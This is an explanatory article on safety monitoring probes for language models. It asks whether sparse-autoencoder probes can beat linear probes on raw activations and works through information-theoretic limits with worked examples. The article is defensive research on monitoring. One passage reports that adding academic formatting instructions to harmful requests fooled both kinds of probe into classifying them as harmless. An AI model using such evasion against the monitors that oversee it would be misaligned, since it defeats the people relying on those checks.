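# Can a transformation of a model's activations reveal more than a simple probe on the raw activations?

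## What are activations, probes and sparse autoencoders?

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and outputs a score for some property of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the activations into another list of numbers, usually far longer, in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for something a person can name. Since at least 2024, they have trained probes on this list instead of the raw activations, and they disagree about whether doing so helps.

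Probes matter mostly because they are cheap. Suppose a company wants to detect when users ask its chatbot for help breaking into computer systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that using a second language model to check every request could double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the chatbot. A probe reuses the activations the chatbot has already computed, so the company pays only for the probe's own arithmetic. AI companies now routinely use probes this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all of Fable's traffic for cybersecurity content and passes whatever it flags to a separate language-model classifier. OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

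### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called an activation, which is typically a list of a few thousand numbers. A request of 200 tokens produces 200 activations at every layer, so whoever builds the probe has to choose which ones to use. They usually pick a single layer, often near the middle, and then either use the last token's activation or pool the activations of all the tokens, for example by taking their average or maximum.

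The probe also needs labels. A label is the answer the probe should give for an example, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built their training data from pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ in as few words as possible. One harmful request asks which printer can print passable twenty-pound notes at home. The harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". A probe can't tell the two apart by detecting the word "printer", because both requests contain it.

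A linear probe gives each coordinate of the activation a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates and a constant, and passes the sum through the logistic function:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The x's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. The logistic function maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula for Anthropic's probes and adds refinements, such as averaging the sum over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag.

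Training repeatedly makes small changes to the probe's weights to lower the total cross-entropy, a penalty computed for each labelled example. If p is the probe's score, the penalty is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0. A harmful request (label 1) has a penalty of about 0.1 if it scores 0.9 and about 2.3 if it scores 0.1. The language model does not change during training.

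At the 7-billion-parameter size, Wu and Wei's last-token probe has 3,584 weights. With only a few hundred labelled examples, many settings of those weights fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new requests. Practitioners therefore regularise the probe by adding a penalty on the size of its weights. An L2 penalty (the sum of the squared weights) shrinks all of them, while an L1 penalty (the sum of their absolute values) drives many of them to exactly zero.

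The company picks a threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on a separate set of examples and gave false alarms the most weight, because harmful requests in this area look much like ordinary defensive security work. They also tried a cascade with two thresholds, which uses the probe's answer when the score is clearly high or low and sends cases between the thresholds to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

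### How to score a probe

Researchers mostly compare probes by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine harmful–harmless pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

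AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so it is useful for comparing probes before anyone has chosen a threshold. But a probe with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold a company actually uses. AUC also depends heavily on how hard the test is. On several public safety datasets, Wu and Wei found that probes were already close to the maximum score after 32 labels. They attribute this to the data, because in many such datasets the words alone reveal the answer. If two methods both reach 0.99 on a test like that, the result is little evidence of which is better.

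A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its examples differ in source or kind from the training examples. Monitors normally face OOD examples, because attackers change their wording, users write in other languages, and builders sometimes aren't allowed to train on real data. For example, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal information in users' messages. The team trained it on synthetic text because training on real messages would have meant using the personal information the detector was meant to protect.

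Probes vary widely in how much accuracy they lose under such a shift. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalize to long ones, and they had to design new kinds of probe for long prompts. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUC above 0.91 on varied real-world datasets for fairly simple probes trained only on synthetic data.

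### Sparse autoencoders

Linear probes already work well on raw activations. Researchers first transformed activations mainly to learn what the numbers in them mean, rather than to improve probes. Single coordinates turned out to be hard to interpret, because networks store more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) gives the standard account, in which networks represent these concepts as overlapping directions.

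For example, an activation with two coordinates can represent three concepts, A, B and C. Each concept has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The activation for a text is the sum of the arrows for the concepts that occur in it. Neither coordinate belongs to any one concept, but a text involving only A has the activation (1, 0), which no other combination of these concepts produces. If all three occur, the arrows cancel and leave (0, 0), the same activation as for a text with none of them. Superposition works as long as few concepts occur together, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on the same condition.

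The first part of the SAE, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a matrix W and adds constants b, which gives one number for each entry of the new list. In the toy case, if the rows of W are the three arrows and the constants are zero, the encoder gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the A-only text.

Next, a rule sets most of those numbers to zero. The simplest rule, ReLU, sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves (1, 0, 0). A top-k rule keeps only the k largest numbers, and JumpReLU keeps only those above a threshold. The entries of the resulting vector z are the SAE's latents.

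Finally, the decoder multiplies each active latent by that latent's own direction in activation space and adds up the results. The set of directions is called the dictionary. For the A-only text, the decoder returns 1 × (1, 0), the original activation. For a text with both A and B, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which points in the same direction as the original but is half as long. Real SAEs also rebuild activations only approximately.

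Nobody sets the matrices by hand. The SAE learns them by minimising a loss, which *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) writes in its most common form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term is the squared distance between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its size, and λ (0.001 in that paper) sets the strength of the penalty. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Other designs control sparsity differently. A top-k rule fixes the number of active latents, and the JumpReLU autoencoders in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) were trained with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their size.

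This loss uses no labels, so an SAE can learn from as much ordinary text as its builders have the resources to process. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used an OpenAI autoencoder with roughly half a million latents, 64 of them active per token, that was first trained on activations from 136 billion tokens. Goodfire's SAE had 32,768 latents, eight for every coordinate of the activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines an SAE as having at least as many latents as the activation has coordinates. The SAE in *Trait-space Monitoring* doesn't meet that definition. It has 256 latents for activations of about 4,000 coordinates, because its builders had little data and feared overfitting.

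Early results suggested that each latent might stand for one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a small, one-layer language model. To describe a latent, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a description. These descriptions can mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a latent described as "mentions of living rooms". It picked out English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent stood for some English words rather than for the concept of a living room.

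### Building an SAE probe

An SAE probe is a classifier trained on SAE latents instead of on the raw activation. The frozen encoder converts the activation into latents, which the classifier takes as input, and the decoder is not used.

Kantamneni and colleagues use a typical method. For each latent, they average its value over the training examples with label 1, do the same for label 0, and take the absolute difference between the two averages. They keep the k latents with the largest differences, where k is 16 or 128, from autoencoders with between about 16,000 and a million latents. Then they fit a logistic regression to those latents, using the same formula as before with an L1 penalty. For the alarm, this means finding the k latents whose average values differ most between harmful and harmless requests and learning a weight for each.

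Tillman and Mossing rank latents in the same way but find that keeping about 1,000 works well. Their better-known variant takes each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a passage. Goodfire replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. These differences matter when two papers disagree, because "SAE probe" can refer to rather different classifiers.

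### How could the latents reveal more?

The encoder computes the latents from the activation alone. If two requests have identical activations, they get identical latents, and nothing computed from those latents can distinguish them (this follows from the data processing inequality). In practice the latents hold less information than the activation. Tillman and Mossing note that a top-k rule destroys some information by setting almost every latent to zero. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues saw the effect of such losses in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). Where their SAE probe for dangerous biology requests did worse than a raw-activation probe, they could close the gap by adding the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild.

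Tillman and Mossing report that their SAE probes beat raw-activation probes, and Rakuten deployed an SAE probe because of Goodfire's results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage. This is partly a disagreement about evidence, but "reveal more" can also mean more information in total, higher accuracy for a probe fitted on limited data, or more understanding for a person, and the answer may differ for each.

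Total information is what an observer with unlimited computation could learn about the label, regardless of the effort required. A telephone directory sorted by number has the same entries as one sorted by name, so the two contain equal total information, even though only the second makes it easy to look up a neighbour.

A probe's accuracy on limited data reflects how much effort it takes to extract information from the activations. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using activations from every layer. On a model with 72 billion parameters, about 240 labels took the probe halfway from chance to its maximum accuracy. On a model with half a billion, it needed about 8,200. The information in the smaller model's activations did not change as labels were added, but the probe needed thousands of them to find it. An SAE has already learned from billions of unlabelled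 tokens which directions tend to recur, so it might reduce the number of labels needed. It might equally discard the one direction the task needs. Finding out which happens requires a comparison on held-out examples with a good probe on the raw activations.

An SAE can help people understand a model even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, a linear probe predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the validation tests for that task. The paper treats this as unsurprising, because a probe can combine every coordinate to predict one thing, while an SAE is meant to find features that people can examine one at a time. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues examined latents this way and found that their SAE probe treated a latent for academic formatting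 instructions, such as "2,000 words, with italics", as a sign that a request was harmless. When they added similar instructions to 300 harmful requests, the probe classified almost all of them as harmless. The instructions also fooled the raw-activation probe.

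## What does the data processing inequality rule out, and what does it leave open?

According to the data processing inequality, no transformation of an activation, including any SAE, can hold more information about a label than the activation itself. But the theorem concerns an ideal observer who knows all the true probabilities and has unlimited computation. A linear probe fitted to a few hundred examples has neither, so a transformation could still make the label easier for it to predict.

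### The proof

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a label Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the label's possible values. A label that is 1 half the time has an entropy of one bit. If only one request in ten is harmful, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because "harmless" is usually a correct guess. H(Y | A) is the average entropy that remains once the ideal observer has seen the activation A. The mutual information is the difference:

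I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common, and every activation leaves the observer 90% sure of the answer. Then 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Now let T be a transformation of A, such as its SAE latents. The conditional mutual information I(Y; A | T) is how much A still adds about Y for an observer who already has T. An observer who receives both A and T learns the same total amount whichever comes first, so there are two ways to expand that total:

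I(Y; A, T) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; T | A)

I(Y; A, T) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; A | T)

Anyone who has A can compute T, so T adds nothing to A and I(Y; T | A) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(Y; A) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; A | T)

The last term, I(Y; A | T), is the exact amount of information about Y that the transformation loses. It cannot be negative, because extra evidence never raises the ideal observer's average uncertainty. Therefore I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; A), which is the data processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues brought this result into the study of probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020).

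The proof still works if the transformation adds random noise, as long as the noise is independent of the label given A. The transformation loses no information about the label if A can be computed from T, or if it merges only activations that give the label the same probability.

### How much a threshold can destroy

Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in every harmful request and 0 in every harmless one, and the two kinds are equally common. The raw activation then determines the label, so it carries one bit of information about it. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 outputs zero for both kinds, so it carries no information about the label, and the loss I(Y; A | T) is the full bit. No classifier that uses only the latent can exceed 50% accuracy, although one that uses the raw feature can reach 100%.

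Usually only part of the information is lost. Suppose the strength is 0.6 in half of the harmful requests, 0.3 in the other half and 0 in the harmless ones. The latent is now active for a quarter of all requests, every one of them harmful. Among the other three quarters, one request in three is harmful, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits, so the latent keeps 0.31 bits of the original 1 bit. The best rule that uses only the latent is right 75% of the time.

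A real SAE has thousands of latents, and another latent may respond to the feature that this one misses. How much information a given SAE loses therefore has to be measured, for example by probing its reconstructions.

### Other ways of scoring

A company running a monitor cares about missed attacks and false alarms rather than bits. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, proved the inequality for any loss function, meaning any way of assigning a penalty to each pair of prediction and true label. Let g be the best possible rule for the latents. Applying the encoder T to the raw activations a and then applying g is itself a rule on raw activations, g(T(a)), and it gives the same answer as g on every request. The best rule on raw activations must therefore be at least as good as g. This holds even if a missed attack is penalized a hundred times as heavily as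 a false alarm. With cross-entropy as the loss, the argument gives the mutual-information version.

The argument covers AUC too, since any score computed from the latents can also be computed from the activation. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) shows that the argument requires no probabilities or averages, only that the observer has at least as many rules available before the transformation as after it.

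This also explains how the inequality can fail for a limited observer. Van Rooyen proves that it still holds when only some rules are permitted, provided that for every rule g permitted on the transformed activation, applying the transformation and then g is permitted on the raw activation. Some fairness requirements meet this condition because they concern only the final decisions. A restriction to linear rules generally does not. If g is linear and the encoder T is not, g(T(a)) is usually not a linear function of the raw activation a, so an observer restricted to linear rules can't use it on a. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computation to future work, but other researchers have studied them since at least 2020.

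### A bit that a linear probe cannot extract

The standard example is exclusive-or. Let an activation have two coordinates, a₁ and a₂, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is 1 when their product is +1 and 0 when it is −1, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label 1 and the other two points have label 0. The full activation determines the label and so contains one bit of information about it, but neither coordinate alone contains any.

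Logistic regression extracts no information about the label here. Both labels have an average activation of (0, 0), so the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero when the weights are zero. Cross-entropy is convex in the weights, so this point is the global minimum. The best logistic probe therefore has zero weights and assigns every activation a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 1 bit, the same as guessing.

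A linear threshold can still reach 75% accuracy, because the rule "answer 1 if a₁ + a₂ is greater than 1" is right in every case except (−1, −1). This rule does not help the logistic probe, because the activation it gets wrong lies farthest on the wrong side of the threshold. With weights of 1 and a constant of −1, the score is 1 for (1, 1), −1 for the two mixed cases and −3 for (−1, −1). The penalties are about 0.45 bits for each of the three correct cases and 4.4 bits for the wrong one, so the average is 1.44 bits, which is worse than ignoring the input. AUC does not show any success either, because by symmetry every linear score on these four points has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

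Multiplying the coordinates before fitting the probe gives a new input that is +1 when the label is 1 and −1 when it is 0. A logistic probe with a weight of 5 then has an average penalty of about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. The probe now recovers essentially the whole bit. The mutual information is one bit both before and after the multiplication, so the inequality holds.

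### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that captures this difference. They fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability for every value of the label. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the average penalty of its best member:

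H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information is the improvement that the input allows:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues require that a predictor always be free to ignore its input, which a logistic regression can do by setting its weights to zero, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. In the exclusive-or example, where V is the set of logistic regressions, usable information is 0 bits for the raw coordinates and 1 bit for their product. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a neural network representation can have high total information but low linearly usable information when it encodes a label in a highly nonlinear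 form.

The choice of family matters even among simple rules. One simple family assigns one probability above a linear threshold and another below it. In the exclusive-or example, it can assign 1 to (1, 1) and one third to the other three inputs, which extracts 0.31 bits. The logistic probe cannot do this, because its probability has to keep falling as the sum falls.

Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages encrypted with RSA, a scheme whose encryption key is public. With unlimited computation, the interceptor could recover the text, so the encrypted and decrypted messages have the same mutual information with any label, such as whether the sender plans an attack. But a practical text classifier can learn almost nothing about the label from the encrypted messages, so decrypting them increases the information it can use.

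Researchers can also measure usable information on real data. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) did this for tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. With a small language model, DistilGPT2, as the family of predictors, the tweets held 0.649 bits of usable information about the label. Their offensive words alone held 0.563 bits, or 87% of that amount. By contrast, Xu and colleagues note that mutual information is notoriously difficult to estimate for data with many dimensions, which includes activations.

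### When a transformation helps

The cross-entropy of any probe splits into three parts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits this decomposition to Zhu and Rudzicz:

average penalty = H(Y) − I(Y; A) + probe error

The probe error is the extra penalty for using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. No transformation changes H(Y), and the inequality forbids any increase in the mutual information. The probe error, on the other hand, can fall. Writing the same equation for T and subtracting gives

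penalty on T − penalty on A = I(Y; A | T) + error on T − error on A

So a transformation improves the probe exactly when it reduces the probe's error by more than the information it destroys. In the exclusive-or example, the transformation reduces the error by one bit and destroys no information. In the threshold example, it destroys one bit and cannot reduce the error, which was already zero because a linear probe could read the raw feature perfectly.

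The possible improvement has a ceiling. A logistic probe can match the label's overall frequency without any input, so its usable information never exceeds the mutual information:

I_V(T → Y) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; A) ≤ H(Y)

If a raw-activation probe already extracts 0.95 bits about a one-bit label, no transformation can add more than 0.05.

The inequality also applies to the activations themselves. A language model computes them from text, so they cannot hold more information about the label than the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues showed that the activations of BERT, an early language model, hold exactly as much information as the sentence, provided that different sentences never get identical activations. If the inequality were a reason to reject SAE probes, it would also be a reason to reject raw-activation probes and train a classifier on the words instead. People use activations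 because the model has already done computation that a small classifier cannot do.

Pimentel and colleagues also found a case where less information gave better predictions. They trained neural-network probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. They assume that the word's identity can be computed from BERT's activation, so the activation must hold at least as much information as the fastText vector. But the fastText probes did better or tied in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The researchers attribute this to finite training sets, which left a larger probe error on BERT's activations. Their probes had several layers, so the problem is not confined to linear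 probes.

### Does this violate the inequality?

Researchers disagree about whether a transformation can violate the data processing inequality, though nobody disputes the calculations. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information "in violation of the data processing inequality", and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) repeats the claim for decryption. Zhang and colleagues use the same definition of usable information but conclude that there is no violation, because a transformation only makes existing information easier to use. Their wording is better because the theorem is about mutual information, I(Y; A), and the quantity that rises is usable information, I_V(A → Y).

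Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, use a third quantity, Bayesian mutual information. It is defined for an observer who has a prior belief and a finite set of examples instead of the true probabilities. In their counterexample to the inequality, the input is a random count whose true mean the observer doesn't know. The probability that the label is 1 is a logistic function of the count minus that mean. The transformation subtracts the true mean from the count.

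Suppose the true mean is 10 and the count is 12. The correct probability is σ(2), or 0.88. An observer who considers means of 8, 10 and 12 equally likely has to average σ(4), σ(2) and σ(0), which gives 0.79. After the subtraction, the observer receives 2 and answers 0.88, so the transformation has improved the prediction even though it is reversible.

Nottingham objects in a blog post that the information enters through the choice of function, because whoever wrote the function knew the true mean and the observer did not. This is right about the counterexample, which does not violate the theorem whether or not the mean is known. If the mean is a fixed, known number, subtracting it is reversible and leaves the mutual information unchanged. If the mean is unknown, the result depends on the mean as well as the count, so the theorem's premise that the result is a function of the count alone fails.

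Nottingham extends the objection to encryption, since nobody can recognise the correct decryption without knowing something about the language. That is true in practice, but the ideal observer in the definition of mutual information already knows how probable every message is. This observer can also do computation that a real classifier cannot. For example, multiplying two coordinates gives a logistic probe one bit, even though the product adds no new information about a particular activation.

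Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself, without human games. By the classical measures, the trained system contains hardly more information than its short program. Finzi and colleagues trace this odd conclusion to the assumption of unlimited computation. For an observer with limited computation, having the program is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of processor-hours.

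The competing claims therefore refer to different observers:

| Quantity | What the observer has | Can a transformation raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | The true probabilities and unlimited computation | No |
| Usable information | The best predictor in a limited family | Yes |
| Bayesian mutual information | A prior belief and a finite set of examples | Yes |

Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, as the number of examples grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches usable information for the observer's family of predictors. If that family includes the true distribution, it also approaches mutual information. With little data, Bayesian mutual information can be negative. When Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to label grammatical relations in English, BERT-type activations made predictions worse than no input until the probes had enough examples. FastText vectors improved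 predictions even with little data.

An SAE adds both of the things in dispute: its encoder performs a computation that a linear probe cannot, and its weights reflect the unlabelled activations it was trained on. Nottingham's point matters for a fair comparison because a raw-activation probe fitted to a few hundred labels was not trained on those unlabelled data. Neither addition gives the SAE any information about a particular request beyond what that request's activation contains.

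### Can an SAE probe learn only a subset of what a linear probe can?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that SAE probes start at a disadvantage. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the commenter reasoned that the latents must contain strictly less information than the raw activations. The commenter also called the latents "basically linear" and concluded that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of the functions available to a linear probe.

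The claim about information doesn't quite follow, because a poor reconstruction does not prove that the latents hold less information than the activation. The inequality guarantees only that they hold no more. In the earlier example with three arrows, the activation (0.5, 0.87) had latents (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returned a vector of half the correct length. Yet the two active latents are enough to solve for the two original coordinates, so the error came from the decoder.

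The claim about functions would be correct if the encoder were linear. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so a linear probe after a linear encoder is a linear probe on the activation. But as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) explains, only an SAE's decoder is linear. The encoder, which produces the probe's input, is nonlinear because it applies ReLU or a similar function.

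The exclusive-or example gives a direct counterexample. Take an SAE with four latents. Its encoder rows are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), every constant is −1, and the rule is ReLU. For the activation (1, 1), the first latent is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the others are negative before ReLU sets them to zero. The full results are:

| Activation | Latents | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
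| (−1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

A linear probe that adds the first two latents and compares the sum with 0.5 is always right, while no linear probe on the raw coordinates exceeds 75% accuracy. If the SAE's decoder uses the same four directions, it rebuilds every activation exactly with one active latent. An SAE with a separate latent for each sign of each coordinate would need two active latents, so a penalty on the number of active latents favours the SAE that solves the task, even though the penalty doesn't depend on the label.

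Real activations may not contain such neat clusters, and training an SAE to reconstruct them does not specifically favor the combination that a monitor needs. The example proves only that the subset claim is false in general. The reverse claim is also false, because in the threshold example a linear probe on the raw feature separates the labels perfectly and no SAE probe can.

The commenter is right in the narrower case of a probe that uses a single ReLU or JumpReLU latent. Any cut-off above zero on that latent gives a flat boundary in activation space, which a linear probe could also draw. A probe that combines several latents, such as the 16 or 128 that Kantamneni and colleagues use, isn't restricted to flat boundaries. The SAE probe is still linear within any region where the same latents stay active, so the functions it has beyond a linear probe's come from latents switching on and off.

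### Rotating and rescaling activations

A reversible linear transformation leaves the mutual information unchanged. It also preserves the usable information for logistic regression, because a probe can adjust its weights to undo the transformation. Training can still find a different probe, because the penalty on the weights may favour a different solution.

Rotating a model's activations neither helps nor hurts an L2-regularised probe trained on them. Applying the same rotation to every activation x and to a probe's weight vector w preserves their lengths and the angle between them. The weighted sum w·x therefore stays the same, and so does the L2 penalty, which is the squared length of w. Since every probe has a rotated version with the same predictions and penalty, the rotated version of the best probe is the best probe for the rotated activations. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets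 mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a similar result for logistic regression without a penalty, if training starts from zero weights and follows the gradient in very small steps.

Principal component analysis is a common example. It rotates the data so that the first coordinate has the largest variance, the second the next largest, and so on. An L2-regularised probe gains nothing from this rotation if the researcher keeps all the coordinates at their original scale.

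Rescaling the coordinates can change what a probe with an L2 penalty learns. If the probe needs a weight of 2 on some coordinate, that weight adds 4 to the penalty. Multiplying the coordinate by 10 means a weight of 0.2 has the same effect and adds only 0.04, so training will rely on the coordinate much more readily. Multiplying every coordinate by the same number only changes the effective strength of the penalty, and tuning that strength undoes the change. Unequal rescaling changes which coordinates the probe tends to use. Statlect's *ridge regression*, a tutorial on linear regression with an L2 penalty, gives the same condition, that the solution stays equivalent after a change of coordinates only if the transformation is orthonormal, as rotations are. The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

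Unlike an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty can change under rotation. The weight vector (1, 0) has an L1 penalty of 1. Rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), with an L1 penalty of 1.41, although its L2 penalty is still 1. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) notes that a learner with an L1 penalty is unaffected by reordering the coordinates but can be affected by rotation. The choice of directions therefore affects an L1 probe even when every choice holds the same information.

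If the raw coordinates have very different scales and have not been standardised, an SAE probe may outperform a raw-activation probe partly because its latents have more convenient scales. Standardising the raw activations and tuning the regularisation penalty separately for each probe removes that explanation and takes almost no extra work.

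## What do sufficient statistics and the Rao-Blackwell theorem add?

The data processing inequality becomes an equality when a transformation keeps all the information the activation contains about the label. Statisticians call such a transformation sufficient. For one monitoring task, the smallest sufficient summary is a single number. The Rao-Blackwell theorem gives a way to improve estimates by averaging out irrelevant noise. An SAE doesn't generally do this for a probe, partly because the theorem is about summaries of a whole dataset, while an SAE summarises one activation at a time.

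### Sufficient for a label

A transformation T is sufficient for a label Y if Y is independent of the activation A given T(A):

P(Y = 1 | A) = P(Y = 1 | T(A))

If a summary T(A) is sufficient for the label Y, the rest of the activation A adds no information about Y once T(A) is known, so the lost information I(Y; A | T) is zero. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) uses the term "predictive sufficient" for this property. A sufficient summary is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient summary.

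The posterior probability η(A) = P(Y = 1 | A) is minimal in this sense. It is sufficient because, among all activations with a posterior of 0.3, the label is 1 with probability 0.3 whatever else differs between them. It is minimal because, by the equation above, we can compute it from any sufficient T(A). Suppose requests about lock-picking and phishing have very different activations, but 30% of each are harmful. Merging the two groups discards the topic but no information about whether a request is harmful.

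The ideal transformation for one monitor therefore reduces thousands of coordinates to one number, which is what a probe tries to estimate. Some decisions need even less information. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) compares two inputs whose posteriors are 0.55 and 0.95. A classifier can treat them alike if it only has to name the more likely class, but not if it has to report a probability. Any strictly increasing function of the posterior is enough to achieve the best possible AUC.

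A real probe's score p is only an approximation to the posterior. Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, uses a bound on what the approximation can cost:

I(Y; A) − I(Y; p) ≤ probe error

As before, the probe error is the extra penalty for not using the true probabilities. The information lost can be much smaller than this error. For example, a probe that always reports half the true probability has a positive error, but its score loses no information because doubling it recovers the true probability.

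Simple probes may be unable to compute the exact posterior probability that a feature is present. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, illustrate this with a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is also wet, rain is more likely, so the wet lawn is weaker evidence for the sprinkler. They model an activation as the sum of the directions of the features that are present, plus Gaussian noise. If a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates equals that feature's posterior. A single ReLU or JumpReLU latent is such a function, so it can't compute the posterior exactly, and a linear probe has the same form. The proof doesn't cover top-k latents, because whether one of them is active depends on all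 the others.

### When one source of evidence is better for every decision

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision and every way of penalizing mistakes. The first source is at least as good if an observer can use it to imitate the second. For example, QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares a signal that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. Reversing the better signal at random one time in three makes it right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time, so whoever has the better signal can follow any strategy designed for the worse one.

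For two possible states, such as harmful and harmless, Blackwell proved the converse, that a source at least as good as another for every decision can be used to imitate the other. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended an equivalence proved by Sherman and Stein from experiments with finitely many outcomes to experiments with any number of outcomes. It also showed that, for two states, one source is at least as good as another exactly when it allows at least as high a detection rate at every false-alarm rate.

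This is a stricter test than mutual information or AUC. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common. A tripwire fires on half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. An allowlist matches half of the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones.

| | Tripwire | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the label | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
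| Best accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Attacks caught with no false alarms | 50% | 0% |
| False alarms when catching every attack | 100% | 50% |

The tripwire is better for a company that can't tolerate false alarms, and the allowlist is better for one that can't miss an attack. Neither source's output can be processed to reproduce the other's. An SAE probe and a raw-activation probe with the same AUC can differ in the same way.

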